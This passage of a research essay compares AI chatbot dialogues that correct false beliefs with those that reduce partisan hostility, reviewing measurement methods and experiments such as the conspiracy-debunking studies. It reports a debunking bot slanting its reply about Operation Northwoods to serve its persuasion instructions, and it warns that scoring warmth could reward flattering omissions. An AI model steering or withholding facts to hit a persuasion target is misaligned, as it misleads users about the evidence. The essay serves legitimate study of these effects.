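# Correcting false beliefs and reducing hostility toward opponents as separate goals for AI dialogue

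## What are the two goals, and how is each measured?

People now discuss politics with chatbots that run on large language models, such as ChatGPT, and social scientists have begun to run experiments on the effects of these conversations. Some experiments try to correct false beliefs. For example, the chatbot gives counterevidence to a participant who thinks fraud decided the 2020 US presidential election. Other experiments try to reduce hostility between people who dislike and distrust each other because of how they vote. A person can give up a false belief and still despise her opponents, or warm to them without changing her beliefs, so these goals are separate, although writers often group them together as reducing polarization.

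Factual correction means moving a person's confidence in a checkable claim toward the level the evidence supports. This can mean raising confidence as well as lowering it, since people sometimes doubt well-supported claims. When the evidence is thin, the right level may be somewhere in the middle.

Affective polarization is dislike and distrust of political opponents, relative to feelings about one's own side. Affective depolarization means reducing that dislike and distrust, whether or not the person's opinions change. It fully succeeds if a socialist and a conservative learn to like each other but still disagree about everything.

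Many studies use "depolarization" for a different goal, moving a person's position on a policy question toward the middle of a scale, which is better called issue moderation. Hruschka and Appel (2026) describe chatbots as tools for "individual depolarization" in a study of whether short chats could reduce extreme views and make people more open to the other side. In *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, the economist Johannes Walter (2025) instructed a chatbot to bring people to the midpoint of a seven-point scale on US support for Ukraine. Moving someone to that midpoint doesn't correct a false belief, because "keep the current level of support" is a policy preference, and it doesn't require them to feel differently about anyone. Among 811 US adults, six minutes with the chatbot moved positions about 0.4 of a scale point closer to the middle than a control conversation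 did. Feelings toward people with very different opinions did not detectably change, though participants reported understanding such people better.

### Rostbøll's four kinds of polarization

In *Polarization and the Democratic System*, the political theorist Rostbøll (2024) sorts uses of the word "polarization" into four kinds and gives each an opposite, so that readers can ask whether that opposite is desirable.

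| Kind | What it consists of | Opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Ideological | Policy views lie far apart, or cluster at two poles | Consensus |
| Intransigent | People insist on their views so rigidly that they will not learn from opponents or accommodate them | Willingness to compromise |
| Affective | People feel anger, dislike and distrust toward the other party's supporters, and trust their own | Absence of negative feeling, which may be apathy or warmth |
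| Sorting | Each party grows uniform inside, in ideology or in social identity | Internally diverse parties, with identities that cut across party lines |

Rostbøll uses taxes to illustrate the difference between ideological and intransigent polarization. A voter who goes from wanting lower taxes to wanting no taxes has polarized ideologically, because the content of her opinion has changed. If she wanted low taxes all along but now treats them as non-negotiable, she has become more intransigent without changing her opinion. "Moderation" can likewise mean either holding centrist views or being willing to compromise, and Rostbøll points out that a radical may be happy to bargain while a centrist refuses to deal with "extremists". He thinks willingness to compromise matters more for democracy, but moderating people's views on issues does not directly produce it.

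The table doesn't include false beliefs. When both parties hold the same false belief, correcting it doesn't change any kind of polarization.

Hostility toward opponents, or affective polarization, can end because people come to like their opponents or because they stop caring about politics. This ambiguity matters for anyone building a chatbot, since a questionnaire that measures only dislike would record both as improvement. Rostbøll thinks democracy needs mutual respect rather than warmth. He treats respect as a principle about how to treat fellow citizens, different in kind from love and hatred, so it can govern one's conduct even toward people one cannot stand. He also argues that hostility sometimes rests on good reasons, which would make its removal a doubtful gain.

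### Measuring belief

Researchers usually measure factual correction by asking people to rate their confidence in a claim from 0 to 100. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked participants to describe in their own words a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. The AI model condensed the description into a single statement. Participants rated that statement from 0 ("definitely false") through 50 ("uncertain") to 100 ("definitely true"), argued with the model for three rounds, and rated the same statement again. This method has the advantage of testing a belief the person actually holds, rather than one from a fixed list, as in older questionnaires.

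What the rating records is change. Whether the change was toward the truth is a further matter, and the researcher has to settle it with information from outside the scale. Write *b* for a person's confidence before the conversation, *b′* for her confidence afterwards, and *e* for the confidence that the evidence supports. The amount of correction is then

|*b* − *e*| − |*b′* − *e*|

Suppose a person's confidence in a claim falls from 80 to 40. If the evidence supports a confidence of 10, their distance from it shrinks from 70 to 30, a gain of 40 points. If the evidence supports 95, the same fall increases the distance from 15 to 55, a loss of 40 points.

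An accuracy-anchored target is a goal for dialogue that counts a change of mind as success only if it moves toward *e*. The value of *e* comes from a reference standard, which is the source, panel, rule or model whose verdict is treated as the truth for this purpose. Any error in the reference standard carries over into the score.

A confidence rating also doesn't show why the person is confident. A belief is justified when the person's evidence supports it and she holds it because of that evidence, but such a belief can still be false. Suppose a woman reads the unemployment rate in the national statistics office's first release, and the office later revises the figure. Her belief was justified but false. Her neighbour, who heard a rumour that happened to match the revised figure, has a true belief without justification. Her brother read the same release but believes the figure only because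 his party's leader repeated it, so his belief is unjustified even though he had good evidence for it. All three might rate their confidence at 90. This matters for chatbots because a chatbot can use a bad argument to persuade someone of something true. Her score improves, but she is no better able to judge the next claim. A person whose justified belief is false has usually reasoned well from the evidence she had, so the way to correct her is to show her the evidence she was missing.

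### Measuring policy positions

Researchers mostly measure policy opinions on a seven-point scale. Walter's Ukraine question ran from 1 (stop any support) to 7 (do whatever it takes to help Ukraine win), with 4 for keeping support at its current level. His main measure of polarization is the average of |opinion − 4| across participants. The calculation is similar to that for factual correction, but it measures distance from the scale's midpoint instead of from the evidence.

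Walter defends the midpoint as a convenience. He writes that most people agree less polarization would be good but stop agreeing once someone names a position to converge on, so he uses the centre of the scale as a neutral reference point. It was also the most popular answer before he screened out the people who gave it. Neutrality between two camps is a fair reason to use the midpoint in an experiment, but only a weak reason to prefer it as an answer. On the Ukraine question, the midpoint meant government policy at the time. If the government had doubled its aid a month earlier, the "unpolarized" answer would have meant twice as much aid, without any new argument for it.

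Distance from the centre also doesn't capture some changes of opinion. A participant who goes from 3 to 5 has switched sides, but her distance from the centre is 1 both times. Walter tracked such cases separately, and they made up about half a percent of his first sample. Distance also doesn't measure how firmly people hold their positions, which is what intransigent polarization is about. Researchers measure this by asking people how certain they are of their opinions. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports that conversations with GPT-4 lowered people's confidence in their political views in an experiment with 1,968 participants. These certainty ratings resemble ratings of factual claims, but a person can be very sure that she wants more housing built without being sure of any particular fact about housing.

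### Measuring hostility

The standard instrument for measuring hostility is the feeling thermometer, a rating from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). It comes from surveys such as the American National Election Studies, whose question, quoted in Fiorina (2024), asks for feelings toward "some of our political leaders and other people who are in the news". Out-party warmth is the rating a person gives to the opposing party or its supporters. Researchers commonly subtract it from her rating of her own party, and Campos and Federico (2025), in *A New Measure of Affective Polarization*, call the difference warmth bias. Someone who gives her own party 85 and the other party 20 has a warmth bias of 65. It falls to 50 if she rates her opponents 15 points higher, but also if she rates her own party 15 points lower and her feelings about her opponents don't change.

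Thermometer ratings also depend on whom the respondent has in mind. Campos and Federico cite an experiment by Druckman and Levendusky in which people rated the other party's voters more warmly than the party itself or its politicians. Druckman, Klar and colleagues (2022), in *(Mis)estimating Affective Polarization*, argue that vague questions exaggerate hostility because respondents fall back on an inaccurate stereotype of the opposing partisan. A chatbot could therefore raise a rating merely by getting the user to picture an ordinary voter instead of a politician or an extremist. That may be worth doing, but it is a smaller achievement than changing how the user feels about the same people.

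The thermometer may not measure feelings. Cardiff University's *The "affective" in affective polarization* (2024) suggests that people who report "cold feelings" may be judging a political outlook, just as someone who says she hates a singer may be expressing her tastes and allegiances more than an emotion. The philosopher Manuel Almagro goes further in the Blog of the APA's *Philosophy as Resistance*, suggesting that such answers may express confidence, often backed by reasons, in the core ideas of a worldview. This is his interpretation of existing surveys, and he presents no test that would distinguish it from the emotional one. If he is right even some of the time, a chatbot that raises out-party warmth may be weakening a conviction, and whether that is an improvement depends on the conviction.

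Other questionnaires divide hostility into parts. Campos and Federico's nine-item scale has three: othering (seeing the other party as fundamentally different), aversion (disliking and avoiding its members) and moralization (seeing one's own partisan identity as a matter of fundamental values). Some surveys ask directly about trust. Walter asked participants how much they agreed that people with a very different opinion "have the same moral values as me". A low score on that item counts as polarization, even though the respondent may be right that the people they have in mind hold different moral values.

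Some researchers measure hostility by how people divide money, because survey answers have no consequences for the respondent. In the dictator game, a player receives a sum and decides how much of it to give to a stranger. In the trust game, the experimenters also triple whatever the player gives, and the stranger may send some of it back. Iyengar and Westwood (2015), in *Fear and Loathing Across Party Lines*, had 1,252 Americans play one game or the other with $10 a round, and varied whether the description of the stranger included a party. Compared with a stranger of no stated party, a fellow partisan received $0.67 more in the dictator game and an opponent $0.63 less. In the trust game, the bonus for fellow partisans shrank to $0.30, while the penalty for opponents stayed at $0.63. Unlike warmth bias, the comparison with a stranger of no stated party separates favouritism toward one's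 own side from animosity toward the other.

A player may transfer little in the trust game because she dislikes her opponent or just because she expects nothing back, and neither game shows what she believes about her opponents or why. Games and questionnaires can also give different results. In Walter's second experiment, on immigration, conversation with the chatbot raised perceived moral similarity with opponents but did not significantly change how much of a dollar participants gave to one of them. Whether the chatbot reduced hostility therefore depends on whether hostility is defined as seeing opponents as morally different or as giving them less money.

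Surveys can also test what people believe about their opponents. A misperception of opponents is a false belief about what the other side thinks, wants or does. It belongs to both goals because it is a factual error that can be checked and corrected, and it may also feed dislike. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) scores the accuracy of such beliefs on a five-point scale and takes a separate 0–100 warmth rating. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) also measures three separate outcomes: affective polarization, perceived polarization on the issues and polarization of people's own attitudes.

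### One user, four numbers

A hypothetical user who wants to talk about crime is 80 percent confident that violent crime in her city rose last year. Police records and a survey of victims both show that it fell, and together they support only about 10 percent confidence that it rose. On a scale from 1 (cut the police budget deeply) to 7 (raise it sharply), where 4 means no change, she picks 6. She rates her warmth toward the other party's voters at 20. She thinks 60 percent of them want to abolish the police, but the figure in a good poll is 15 percent.

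| | Now | Factual correction | Affective depolarization | Issue moderation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence that crime rose | 80 | Down toward 10 | Ignores it | Ignores it |
| Position on police budget | 6 | Ignores it | Ignores it | Down toward 4 |
| Out-party warmth | 20 | Ignores it | Up | Ignores it |
| Estimate of opponents who would abolish the police | 60% | Down toward 15% | May use it as a means, but does not score it | Ignores it |

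A chatbot can fully achieve any one of these goals while failing at the others. If the conversation leaves her at 80, 4, 20 and 60, an experimenter using Walter's measure would record two full points of depolarization, even though she still has the facts wrong and still dislikes the same people for wanting something most of them do not want. If it leaves her at 10, 6, 20 and 15, she has both facts right, but her politics and dislikes have not changed. She might also change her position on the budget if she wanted more police because she thought crime was rising. A user who wanted more police because response times were slow would have no reason to change. Neither reaction affects the chatbot's score for factual correction.

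The result in the last row can also reverse. Suppose the poll had found that 75 percent of the other party's voters wanted to abolish the police. Correction would then raise her estimate, and her warmth might well fall. A chatbot instructed to raise warmth would then score better on its own measure by not mentioning the poll.

The choice of measure matters because an assistant learns to produce whatever its developers score in training or evaluation. So far, experimenters have mostly set the target through written instructions. Walter told one copy of GPT-4o to bring participants to option 4, and told another copy, his "neutral" control, to leave them more confident in the stance they came with. The two copies had measurably different effects on participants. Training would apply such a target to every conversation the assistant has, and would reward any method that improved the score. Rewarding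 out-party warmth would encourage candid explanations of what opponents think, but also flattering omissions about them. Rewarding a drop in confidence would encourage the assistant to weaken well-founded beliefs as much as baseless ones. A target based on accuracy avoids this last problem only to the extent that its reference standard is right.

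## How do AI dialogues correct false beliefs?

Most experiments on factual correction by chatbot have dealt with conspiracy theories, which explain important events as secret plots by powerful people. Psychologists have long used belief in these theories as the standard example of resistance to evidence. On one influential view, people hold them because they satisfy a need, such as for certainty or a sense of control, that counterevidence does not meet. In 2024, Costello and colleagues suspected instead that earlier corrections had failed because they were too generic. Believers often know a great deal about their subject, and two people who believe the same theory may have different reasons, so a standard rebuttal tends to miss the reader's own reasons. A large language model can respond to whatever each person brings up.

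### The procedure

The experiments below use the method of the 2024 study, with small variations. The participant describes her theory, rates how strongly she believes a model's one-sentence summary of it, argues with the model for three rounds and rates the summary again. The researchers instruct the model to write a summary she would agree with, without calling the belief a conspiracy theory or passing judgment on it. They usually analyse only participants whose first rating is at least 50 out of 100 and whose answers a language model classifies as expressing a conspiracy theory.

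The survey software randomly assigns each participant to a debunking conversation or to a control conversation about something unrelated, such as whether cats or dogs make better companions. In the debunking conversation, the model receives the participant's sentence, rating and reasons, and an instruction to "very effectively persuade" them to stop believing the theory.

Knowing why someone holds a belief lets the model tailor its reply. If someone thinks NASA faked the moon landings because the flag seems to wave, the model can explain that the flag hung from a horizontal rod along its top edge. If someone distrusts the government, the model might instead point out that thousands of people would have had to keep the secret for over fifty years. Models made both points in these experiments. The 2024 conversations averaged 8.4 minutes, and the model's replies often ran to hundreds of words.

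The model is instructed to persuade participants to be less confident in their theory, whatever the evidence supports. This makes their beliefs more accurate only when the theory is false, or at least much less likely than they think. Nearly all, but not all, of the theories people named meet this condition.

### The 2024 results

In two main experiments, Costello and colleagues ran the procedure with GPT-4 Turbo and 2,190 believers. Belief fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first experiment and by 12.3 points more in the second, or about 20 percent of its starting level. In the first experiment, 27 percent of participants who talked with the debunking model ended below the midpoint of the belief scale, compared with 2 percent of the control group. Belief also fell for politically charged theories, including those about fraud in the 2020 election (10.6 points) and the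 COVID-19 pandemic (11.8 points).

The researchers contacted participants in the first experiment again after ten days and after two months, and found no detectable return to their original beliefs. About 14 percent did not answer, but even if all of them had gone back to those beliefs, the difference from the control group would still be 12.7 points. Such a lasting effect is unusual for an eight-minute conversation, and it counts against the idea that people were only being polite to the experimenter.

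Belief in conspiracy theories that participants hadn't discussed also fell. Their average belief in 15 popular theories, which they had rated beforehand, dropped by 3.1 points after the debunking conversation and was still 2.5 points lower two months later. In the second experiment, participants became more willing to unfollow social media accounts that promote the theory they had discussed, and more willing to ignore or argue with people who believe it. These are sensible reactions to learning that a theory is false, but they don't show greater warmth toward the people who still believe it.

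To check whether the model had persuaded people with accurate information, the researchers hired a professional fact-checker to examine 128 claims from example conversations on the 11 main groups of theories. The checker rated 127 of them true and the other misleading, and found no political slant. This is reassuring about GPT-4 Turbo on familiar topics, but the sample is small: a typical conversation in later experiments with the same design contained about 26 factual claims, so 128 claims would fill roughly five conversations.

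About 1 percent of participants named a conspiracy that really happened, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's secret programme of mind-control experiments. Their belief did not fall detectably, and the effect on them differed significantly from the effect on everyone else. It would be good if the dialogue reduced only false beliefs, but this group was too small to estimate the effect precisely, and the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a fall of 39 points to a rise of 52.

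For Semafor's *Conversations with AI chatbot significantly reduced conspiracy beliefs* (2024), a reporter gave the bot material about Operation Northwoods, a Cold War proposal within the US government to commit terrorist acts against Americans in order to build support for a war with Cuba. The bot agreed that the plan had existed, but argued that it reflected a "functional government" because nobody had carried it out. Costello told the reporter that it was not ideal for the bot to take a position like this, and guessed that it was still trying to steer her away from conspiratorial thinking in general. Such a reply can be factually accurate and still serve the bot's instructions better than it serves the reader. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports that models told to argue for conspiracy theories can also raise belief in them.

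### Which part of the dialogue does the work?

Besides facts, a debunking conversation contains patience, flattery, fluent prose and a machine that people may regard as impartial. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tried to separate the effects of these features in two experiments with 2,193 US adults. In the first, 1,290 believers talked with GPT-4. One group had a close copy of the 2024 conversation, called the baseline, and seven others had versions with one feature changed. In the second, with 903 believers and the newer GPT-5.2, the researchers compared the baseline with a single written message and with a conversation about an unrelated topic. In both experiments, participants' initial belief averaged about 81 out of 100.

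| Version | What changed | Average fall in belief (points) | Began above 50 and ended below it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First experiment (GPT-4)** | | | |
| Baseline | Nothing | 10.9 | 16.5% |
| Just-the-Facts | The model informs and has no instruction to persuade | 11.6 | 17.5% |
| Concise | Replies are about half as long | 13.8 | 19.5% |
| Overt | Participants learn beforehand that the AI will try to change their minds | 9.1 | 14.8% |
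| Adversarial | Participants learn that they will be debating the AI | 11.9 | 15.0% |
| Abstracted Summary | The rated sentence leaves out the participant's own evidence | 13.3 | 19.0% |
| Belief-First Rating | Participants rate their belief before elaborating on it | 10.3 | 20.3% |
| No Facts | The model may not use evidence or reasoning | 3.8 | 5.7% |
| **Second experiment (GPT-5.2)** | | | |
| Baseline | Nothing | 14.6 | 23.1% |
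| Single Message | One tailored message, with no conversation | 11.8 | 16.8% |
| Control | A conversation about an unrelated topic | 1.4 | 1.5% |

No Facts is the only altered version that clearly did worse than the baseline. Belief fell by 3.8 points with No Facts and by 10.9 points with the baseline. Some of each fall would probably have happened anyway, since belief in the second experiment's control group fell by 1.4 points after chats about pets, firefighters or doctors. Subtracting 1.4 from both figures leaves 2.4 points for No Facts and 9.5 for the baseline, so No Facts had about a quarter of the baseline's effect. This estimate is rough because the control group comes from a different experiment.

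The No Facts instructions forbade the model to use "rationality, counterevidence, critical thinking, alternative explanations" or other reason-based persuasion, but required it to make clear that it thought the theory was false. The model told stories and drew analogies about mistaken beliefs. 91 percent of its opening messages included a request to think about the people affected by the events, such as the victims and first responders of the September 11 attacks. It averaged fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about 13 for the other versions.

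The researchers did more than remove facts, because the model replaced them with appeals to feeling. Those appeals may have annoyed people, which could explain part of the weaker result. To see which kinds of message were associated with belief change, Costello and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the model's opening message in each conversation on 16 persuasive strategies, which they combined into five groups. Belief fell by 4.9 points more for each additional standard deviation of evidence and rebuttal, and by 3.2 points more for each additional standard deviation of reference to sources and experts. Rapport and storytelling had no clear association with belief change. Appeals to empathy and harm had none in the main analysis but a small negative association in a second one, so annoyance may have contributed a little.

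These associations are weaker evidence than the comparison between randomly assigned groups. The model may give a more factual reply to a theory that is easy to refute, and people may also give up such a theory more easily, which would produce the same pattern even if the facts had no effect. But the participants' own explanations are consistent with the facts having an effect. People whose belief had fallen mostly credited facts and logic that addressed their particular claims, and few mentioned the AI's expertise or trustworthiness. Those whose belief had not changed often complained of thin evidence, and some thought the AI was biased.

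The No Facts instruction removed specific facts, citations and reasoning all at once, so the result also doesn't show which of them matters. The Concise version contained about a third fewer factual claims than the baseline and worked at least as well, which suggests that a few relevant points can be as effective as a long list.

The Just-the-Facts version is the most interesting for anyone choosing an assistant's goal. Its instructions told the model to give accurate information about the state of the evidence, address the participant's claims in detail, and explain what this implied about whether the theory was true, but not to change anyone's mind. The model became much less chatty and friendly (1.4 standard deviations lower on rapport), but it used about as much evidence and lowered belief by about as much as the model told to persuade. These instructions are close to an accuracy-anchored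 target. However, nearly all the theories were false, so the experiment can't show whether the same instructions would raise a person's confidence in a conspiracy that really happened.

### Trust, conversation or measurement?

The other versions test explanations that have little to do with evidence. One is that people defer to the AI. Participants in the baseline read that the AI was "neutral and non-judgmental", although it had been instructed to talk them out of a belief. If the effect depended on participants thinking the AI was neutral, it should have shrunk in the Overt version, where they knew what the AI was trying to do. Belief fell by 9.1 points there, slightly less than in the baseline but not detectably so.

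Debunking conversations worked better on people who trusted AI more, but still had a sizable effect on those who trusted it less. Costello and colleagues combined their second experiment with the two from 2024, for a total of 2,594 people. Relative to the control group, the conversations lowered belief by 10.7 points among participants whose trust in AI was one standard deviation below average, and by 17.4 points among those one standard deviation above average.

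Other researchers have varied who participants think they are talking to. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found similar reductions when participants believed they were talking with a human expert. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), a separate team from the group behind the original experiments, conclude in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* that chatbots succeed "despite" people's awareness that they are dealing with an AI. However, a chatbot can be less persuasive when people suspect it of taking sides. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, participants in the stronger of two treatments were less likely to call the model persuasive and reported slightly less trust in chatbots afterwards. People will suspect a political assistant of bias more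 often than a chatbot that discusses the moon landings.

Most of the benefit seems to come from the first good answer, though going back and forth may add something. A single tailored message kept about 79 percent of the effect, with a plausible range from 58 to 101 percent, which suggests that three rounds of conversation don't work mainly by wearing people down. The effect also doesn't seem to depend on a patient, friendly exchange lowering people's defences, since announcing a debate did not weaken it. Costello and colleagues infer that humans might do about as well if they had the same evidence available. Few people do, because a debunker who knows the Kennedy assassination thoroughly may know nothing about vaccines.

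The way belief was measured could also have produced the fall in ratings. Asking people to elaborate on a belief can expose gaps in their understanding, so a rating taken just afterward might be an unusual baseline. And if the rated sentence includes the participant's evidence ("the flag waved, so NASA faked the landings"), her rating may fall because she gives up the point about the flag, even though she is just as sure that NASA faked the landings. Belief-First Rating addresses the first problem and Abstracted Summary the second, and belief fell by about the same amount in both. The control group rules out another explanation, that people who start with extreme ratings drift back toward the middle.

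These null results are imprecise. With roughly 130 to 160 people in each altered version, the first experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 6 or 7 points, which is more than half of the baseline effect. A change that removed a third of the effect would probably have gone unnoticed. Under the researchers' statistical model, each version other than No Facts had at least a 97 percent probability of keeping at least half of the baseline effect. This shows that none of these features is essential, but they may still contribute to the effect.

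### Theories about events that have just happened

If AI dialogues work because of the evidence they present, they should be less effective when little evidence is available. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) tested this shortly after the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 and the assassination of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The analysis included 472 people with conspiratorial views about the first event and 1,042 with such views about the second. Participants talked for at least five rounds with a version of Google's Gemini, read a list of 15 checked facts about the event, or debated cats versus dogs with the model.

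The conversations lowered people's confidence in their own theories by 7.0 points (Trump) and 7.5 points (Kirk) compared with the chat about pets, and by 5.6 and 6.5 points compared with the list of facts. These effects are smaller than those for older theories. But the list already contained much of what the public knew, so answering a person's particular suspicion seems to help even when little is known.

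The model also argued differently when less information was available. Almost nothing was publicly known about the motives of the man who shot at Trump, and in those conversations the model relied less on facts and logic than it did with classic theories. It relied more on advice to wait for evidence, open questions, and the value of credible sources. In the Kirk conversations, where more information was available, it argued much as it did about classic theories. Advising people to wait for evidence doesn't refute a theory, but it can still correct a belief held more confidently than the evidence supports. The same advice would also lower confidence in a real plot that nobody had yet uncovered. The researchers hope that debunking would fail against a true conspiracy, but they note that this requires evidence of the conspiracy to be available.

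The model can also be wrong about recent events. In 34 of the Kirk conversations, it told the participant that Kirk had not been murdered, presumably because the killing happened after its training data ended. Only seven of these conversations were with people in the main analysis, and leaving them out made little difference to the immediate results. But when a chatbot denies a well-documented murder, it gives people who already suspect a cover-up another reason to suspect one.

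Several hoped-for wider effects did not appear:

- Trust in the official explanation did not rise after the Trump conversations, perhaps because there was hardly an official explanation to trust. It rose by 5.1 points after the Kirk conversations compared with the chat about pets, but not significantly compared with the list of facts.
- Support for political violence, which the researchers measured only in the Kirk experiment, did not change. It was already low in every group.
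- About a month after the Kirk conversations, participants were no less conspiratorial about a new event, a mass shooting at a Latter-day Saints church in Michigan. The difference was half a point.
- Belief in other popular conspiracy theories was 3.3 points lower at that follow-up, which was barely significant. The difference shrank to 2.3 points and lost significance once the researchers adjusted for who had come back to answer.

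The Trump follow-up was more encouraging. Two months later, after police found a second gunman near Trump, people who had discussed the first attempt with the debunking model had about half the odds of saying that the truth about the second would stay hidden from most people. That analysis included 270 returning believers, and the researchers had not preregistered the study's analyses. The failed prediction about the church shooting deserves more weight because it came from a larger, preregistered study. Costello, Rabb and colleagues call the evidence for spillover suggestive.

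### How far beliefs moved, and in whom

Most participants still believed their theory after the conversation. In the second experiment of *Just the Facts*, average belief in the baseline group fell from 80.5 to 65.9, and more than three quarters of those who began above the midpoint did not drop below it. If the evidence supports a confidence of 5 in a typical theory of this kind, then by the formula for factual correction, the conversation closed 14.6 of the 75.5 points between the average participant and the evidence, or about a fifth. The technology news site The Decoder made a similar observation about the 2024 experiments, where average belief afterwards was still above 60.

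In the 2024 data, the dialogues had less effect on committed believers. Among people who called their theory extremely important to their view of the world, belief fell by only 5.8 points relative to the control group. Daniel Toribio-Flórez, a psychologist at the University of Kent, says in Science Media Centre Spain's *Conversing with a chatbot helps to reduce beliefs in conspiracy theories* (2024) that someone who goes from 95 to 85 percent confidence has acquired a doubt but still believes the theory. He expects the method to work less well with radicalised groups. The newer data are somewhat more encouraging. In *Just the Facts*, belief fell by 9.8 points relative to the control group among people who rated their theory very or extremely important, and by 14.7 among the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. Belief still fell by 7.3 points among participants whose friends and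 family largely shared the theory. Researchers have also tried the method on antisemitic conspiracy theories, which people may believe partly out of prejudice. That work appears on the website of the ADL, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism.

All of these people had volunteered for paid online surveys, and the participants in *Just the Facts* were more educated and less religious than American adults overall. They did not know beforehand that the study was about conspiracy theories, but they were willing to write several paragraphs and read a machine's reply. Outside a survey, the people with the firmest beliefs may never start the conversation. Costello told Axios that the method is "not a miracle cure". In Axios' *Chatbots can chip away at belief in conspiracy theories* (2024), Robbie Sutton, a social psychologist at the University of Kent who studies conspiracy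 theories, predicts that debunking bots will themselves become the subject of conspiracy theories, which would scare the firmest believers away.

Costello and colleagues took the results as a challenge to the view that needs and motives are the main drivers of conspiracy belief. Sutton also disputes this interpretation, telling Semafor that it misrepresents the existing theories and "confuses the cure with the cause". Evidence can remove a belief even if a psychological need produced it. A man who has lost his job might adopt a theory about a secret elite because it makes sense of his misfortune, then give it up when someone shows him that his evidence is bad. He would still be out of work and want an explanation, so he may adopt another theory.

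Sutton's argument is logically sound, and the No Facts condition does not refute it. A few minutes of sympathetic stories about other people's suffering are not a serious attempt to give anyone security or control over their life, so their failure is weak evidence about what would happen if someone did meet those needs. Toribio-Flórez also thinks it is too early to rule out interventions that try to meet them. But if unmet needs simply pushed people from one theory to the next, belief in other theories should have risen after a debunking conversation, or the original belief should have gradually returned. Neither happened over two months in the 2024 experiment. The researchers mainly recorded beliefs and intentions, not how secure or powerless people felt, so a need may well persist without leading someone to a new theory in that time.

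## How do AI dialogues reduce hostility toward opponents?

A chatbot can't refute someone's dislike of Republicans the way it can refute the claim that NASA faked the moon landings, because a dislike is not a claim. Researchers who want to reduce hostility have therefore varied how politely the chatbot argues, which party it speaks for, and which side the participant has to defend. Most of these ideas come from earlier research on conversations between people.

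### Two strangers on a video call

For *The promise and pitfalls of cross-partisan conversations for reducing affective polarization*, Santoro and Broockman (2022) paired Democrats with Republicans for short video calls. In their first experiment, 478 people talked for about 12 minutes about their idea of a perfect day. The researchers told only one of two groups beforehand that their partners supported the other party. Both groups had the same kind of conversation, so comparing them shows the effect of knowing that the stranger is a political opponent.

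People who knew rated the other party's voters 9 degrees warmer on the 0–100 thermometer than people who didn't. They also thought those voters had more respect for the participants' own side. Both effects had vanished three months later. Even immediately after the call, the researchers detected no change in participants' policy views or their willingness to put democratic norms above party. They also detected no change in warmth toward the other party's politicians after correcting for the number of outcomes tested.

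The second experiment, with 338 people, added two political conversations. In one, each person explained what they liked about their own party, and in the other, what they disliked about their partner's party. Talking about a perfect day again raised warmth by a similar amount, but neither political conversation had a detectable effect. The groups were too small to rule out a modest effect, though the perfect-day conversation raised warmth significantly more than the political ones did.

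People who had explained why they liked their own party felt less listened to than those in the comparison group. Conversations in which people criticised the other party lasted a median of 18 minutes, about four minutes longer than the others, and participants afterwards thought dialogue between the parties was more important. In many of the recordings the researchers listened to, people agreed with their partner's criticisms of their own party.

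Santoro and Broockman conclude that encouraging people to discuss disagreements can undermine the benefits of contact. But the political conversations also made people talk about their party loyalties, which the researchers acknowledge could explain the result instead. No one had to discuss a particular issue, such as gun laws, on which a Democrat and a Republican might disagree without attacking each other's party. Chatbots are useful for studying this kind of disagreement because they can disagree with hundreds of people about an issue in whatever way the researcher chooses.

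### Arguing politely

Hruschka and Appel, in *Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence*, had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, argue against people's strongest political views. Across two experiments, 1,035 Americans rated their positions on the war in Ukraine, the budget deficit, gun regulation and energy policy on 11-point scales. The chatbot then discussed the issue on which each participant had given the most extreme answer, starting from a few sentences the participant had written about it. Participants had to send at least six messages.

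Every political version of the chatbot had instructions to give counterarguments. The versions differed in how they presented them:

- The **unreceptive** version avoided words that signal openness to the other person's view and used words that signal the opposite.
- The **receptive** version, which appeared only in the first experiment, practised conversational receptiveness. This is a way of speaking that shows openness to the other person's view, for example by hedging, acknowledging what she has said and not flatly denying it.
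- The **listening** version did the same and added active listening, which means showing non-judgmental interest in what someone thinks and trying to understand it. In a text chat, this mostly meant ending each message with a question.

A control group chatted about their experiences with firefighters.

The chatbot's manner made no detectable difference to opinions. Pooling both experiments, the unreceptive version moved people closer to the middle of the scale than the control did by 0.28 standard deviations, and the listening version by 0.27. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's scores spread. By convention, psychologists call an effect of 0.2 small and one of 0.5 medium.)

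The chatbot's manner did affect how participants felt toward opponents. Participants rated how warmly they felt toward a person who would disagree with them on the issue. The listening version raised this rating by 0.23 standard deviations more than the control and by 0.55 more than the unreceptive version. Participants also rated how well words such as "selfish", "mean" and "intelligent" described such a person. These ratings were 0.31 more favorable with the listening version than with either the control or the unreceptive version.

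Together, the thermometer results suggest that the unreceptive chatbot made people colder toward their opponents than a chat about firefighters did, though the character ratings don't show this. So the gap of 0.55 partly reflects harm done by the unreceptive version. Comparing the courteous political chatbot with the firefighter chat gives a better estimate of its effect, which is small. Every chatbot that argued had instructions about its manner, so the experiments don't show where an ordinary assistant would fall between the courteous and unreceptive versions.

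Hruschka and Appel's experiments also don't establish whether the polite wording or the questions produced the warmth. In the first experiment, the receptive version without questions led to more warmth than the unreceptive version but not more than the control, which might suggest that polite wording only prevents a loss of warmth and that questions increase it. But Hruschka and Appel did not observe different effects for the polite versions with and without questions, so they dropped one from the second experiment, and they say their design doesn't allow a fine comparison.

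Participants knew they were talking to an AI but rated human opponents, so some of the good feeling seems to have carried over from the AI to people. After talking to the listening version, participants were also more willing to talk with a person who disagreed with them than after talking to the unreceptive one. Their own messages became more receptive too, but when asked to reply to another participant's opinion on a different topic, they were no more receptive than other participants. The researchers measured all of this right after the chat, so nobody knows how long the warmth lasted.

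### An opponent who agrees

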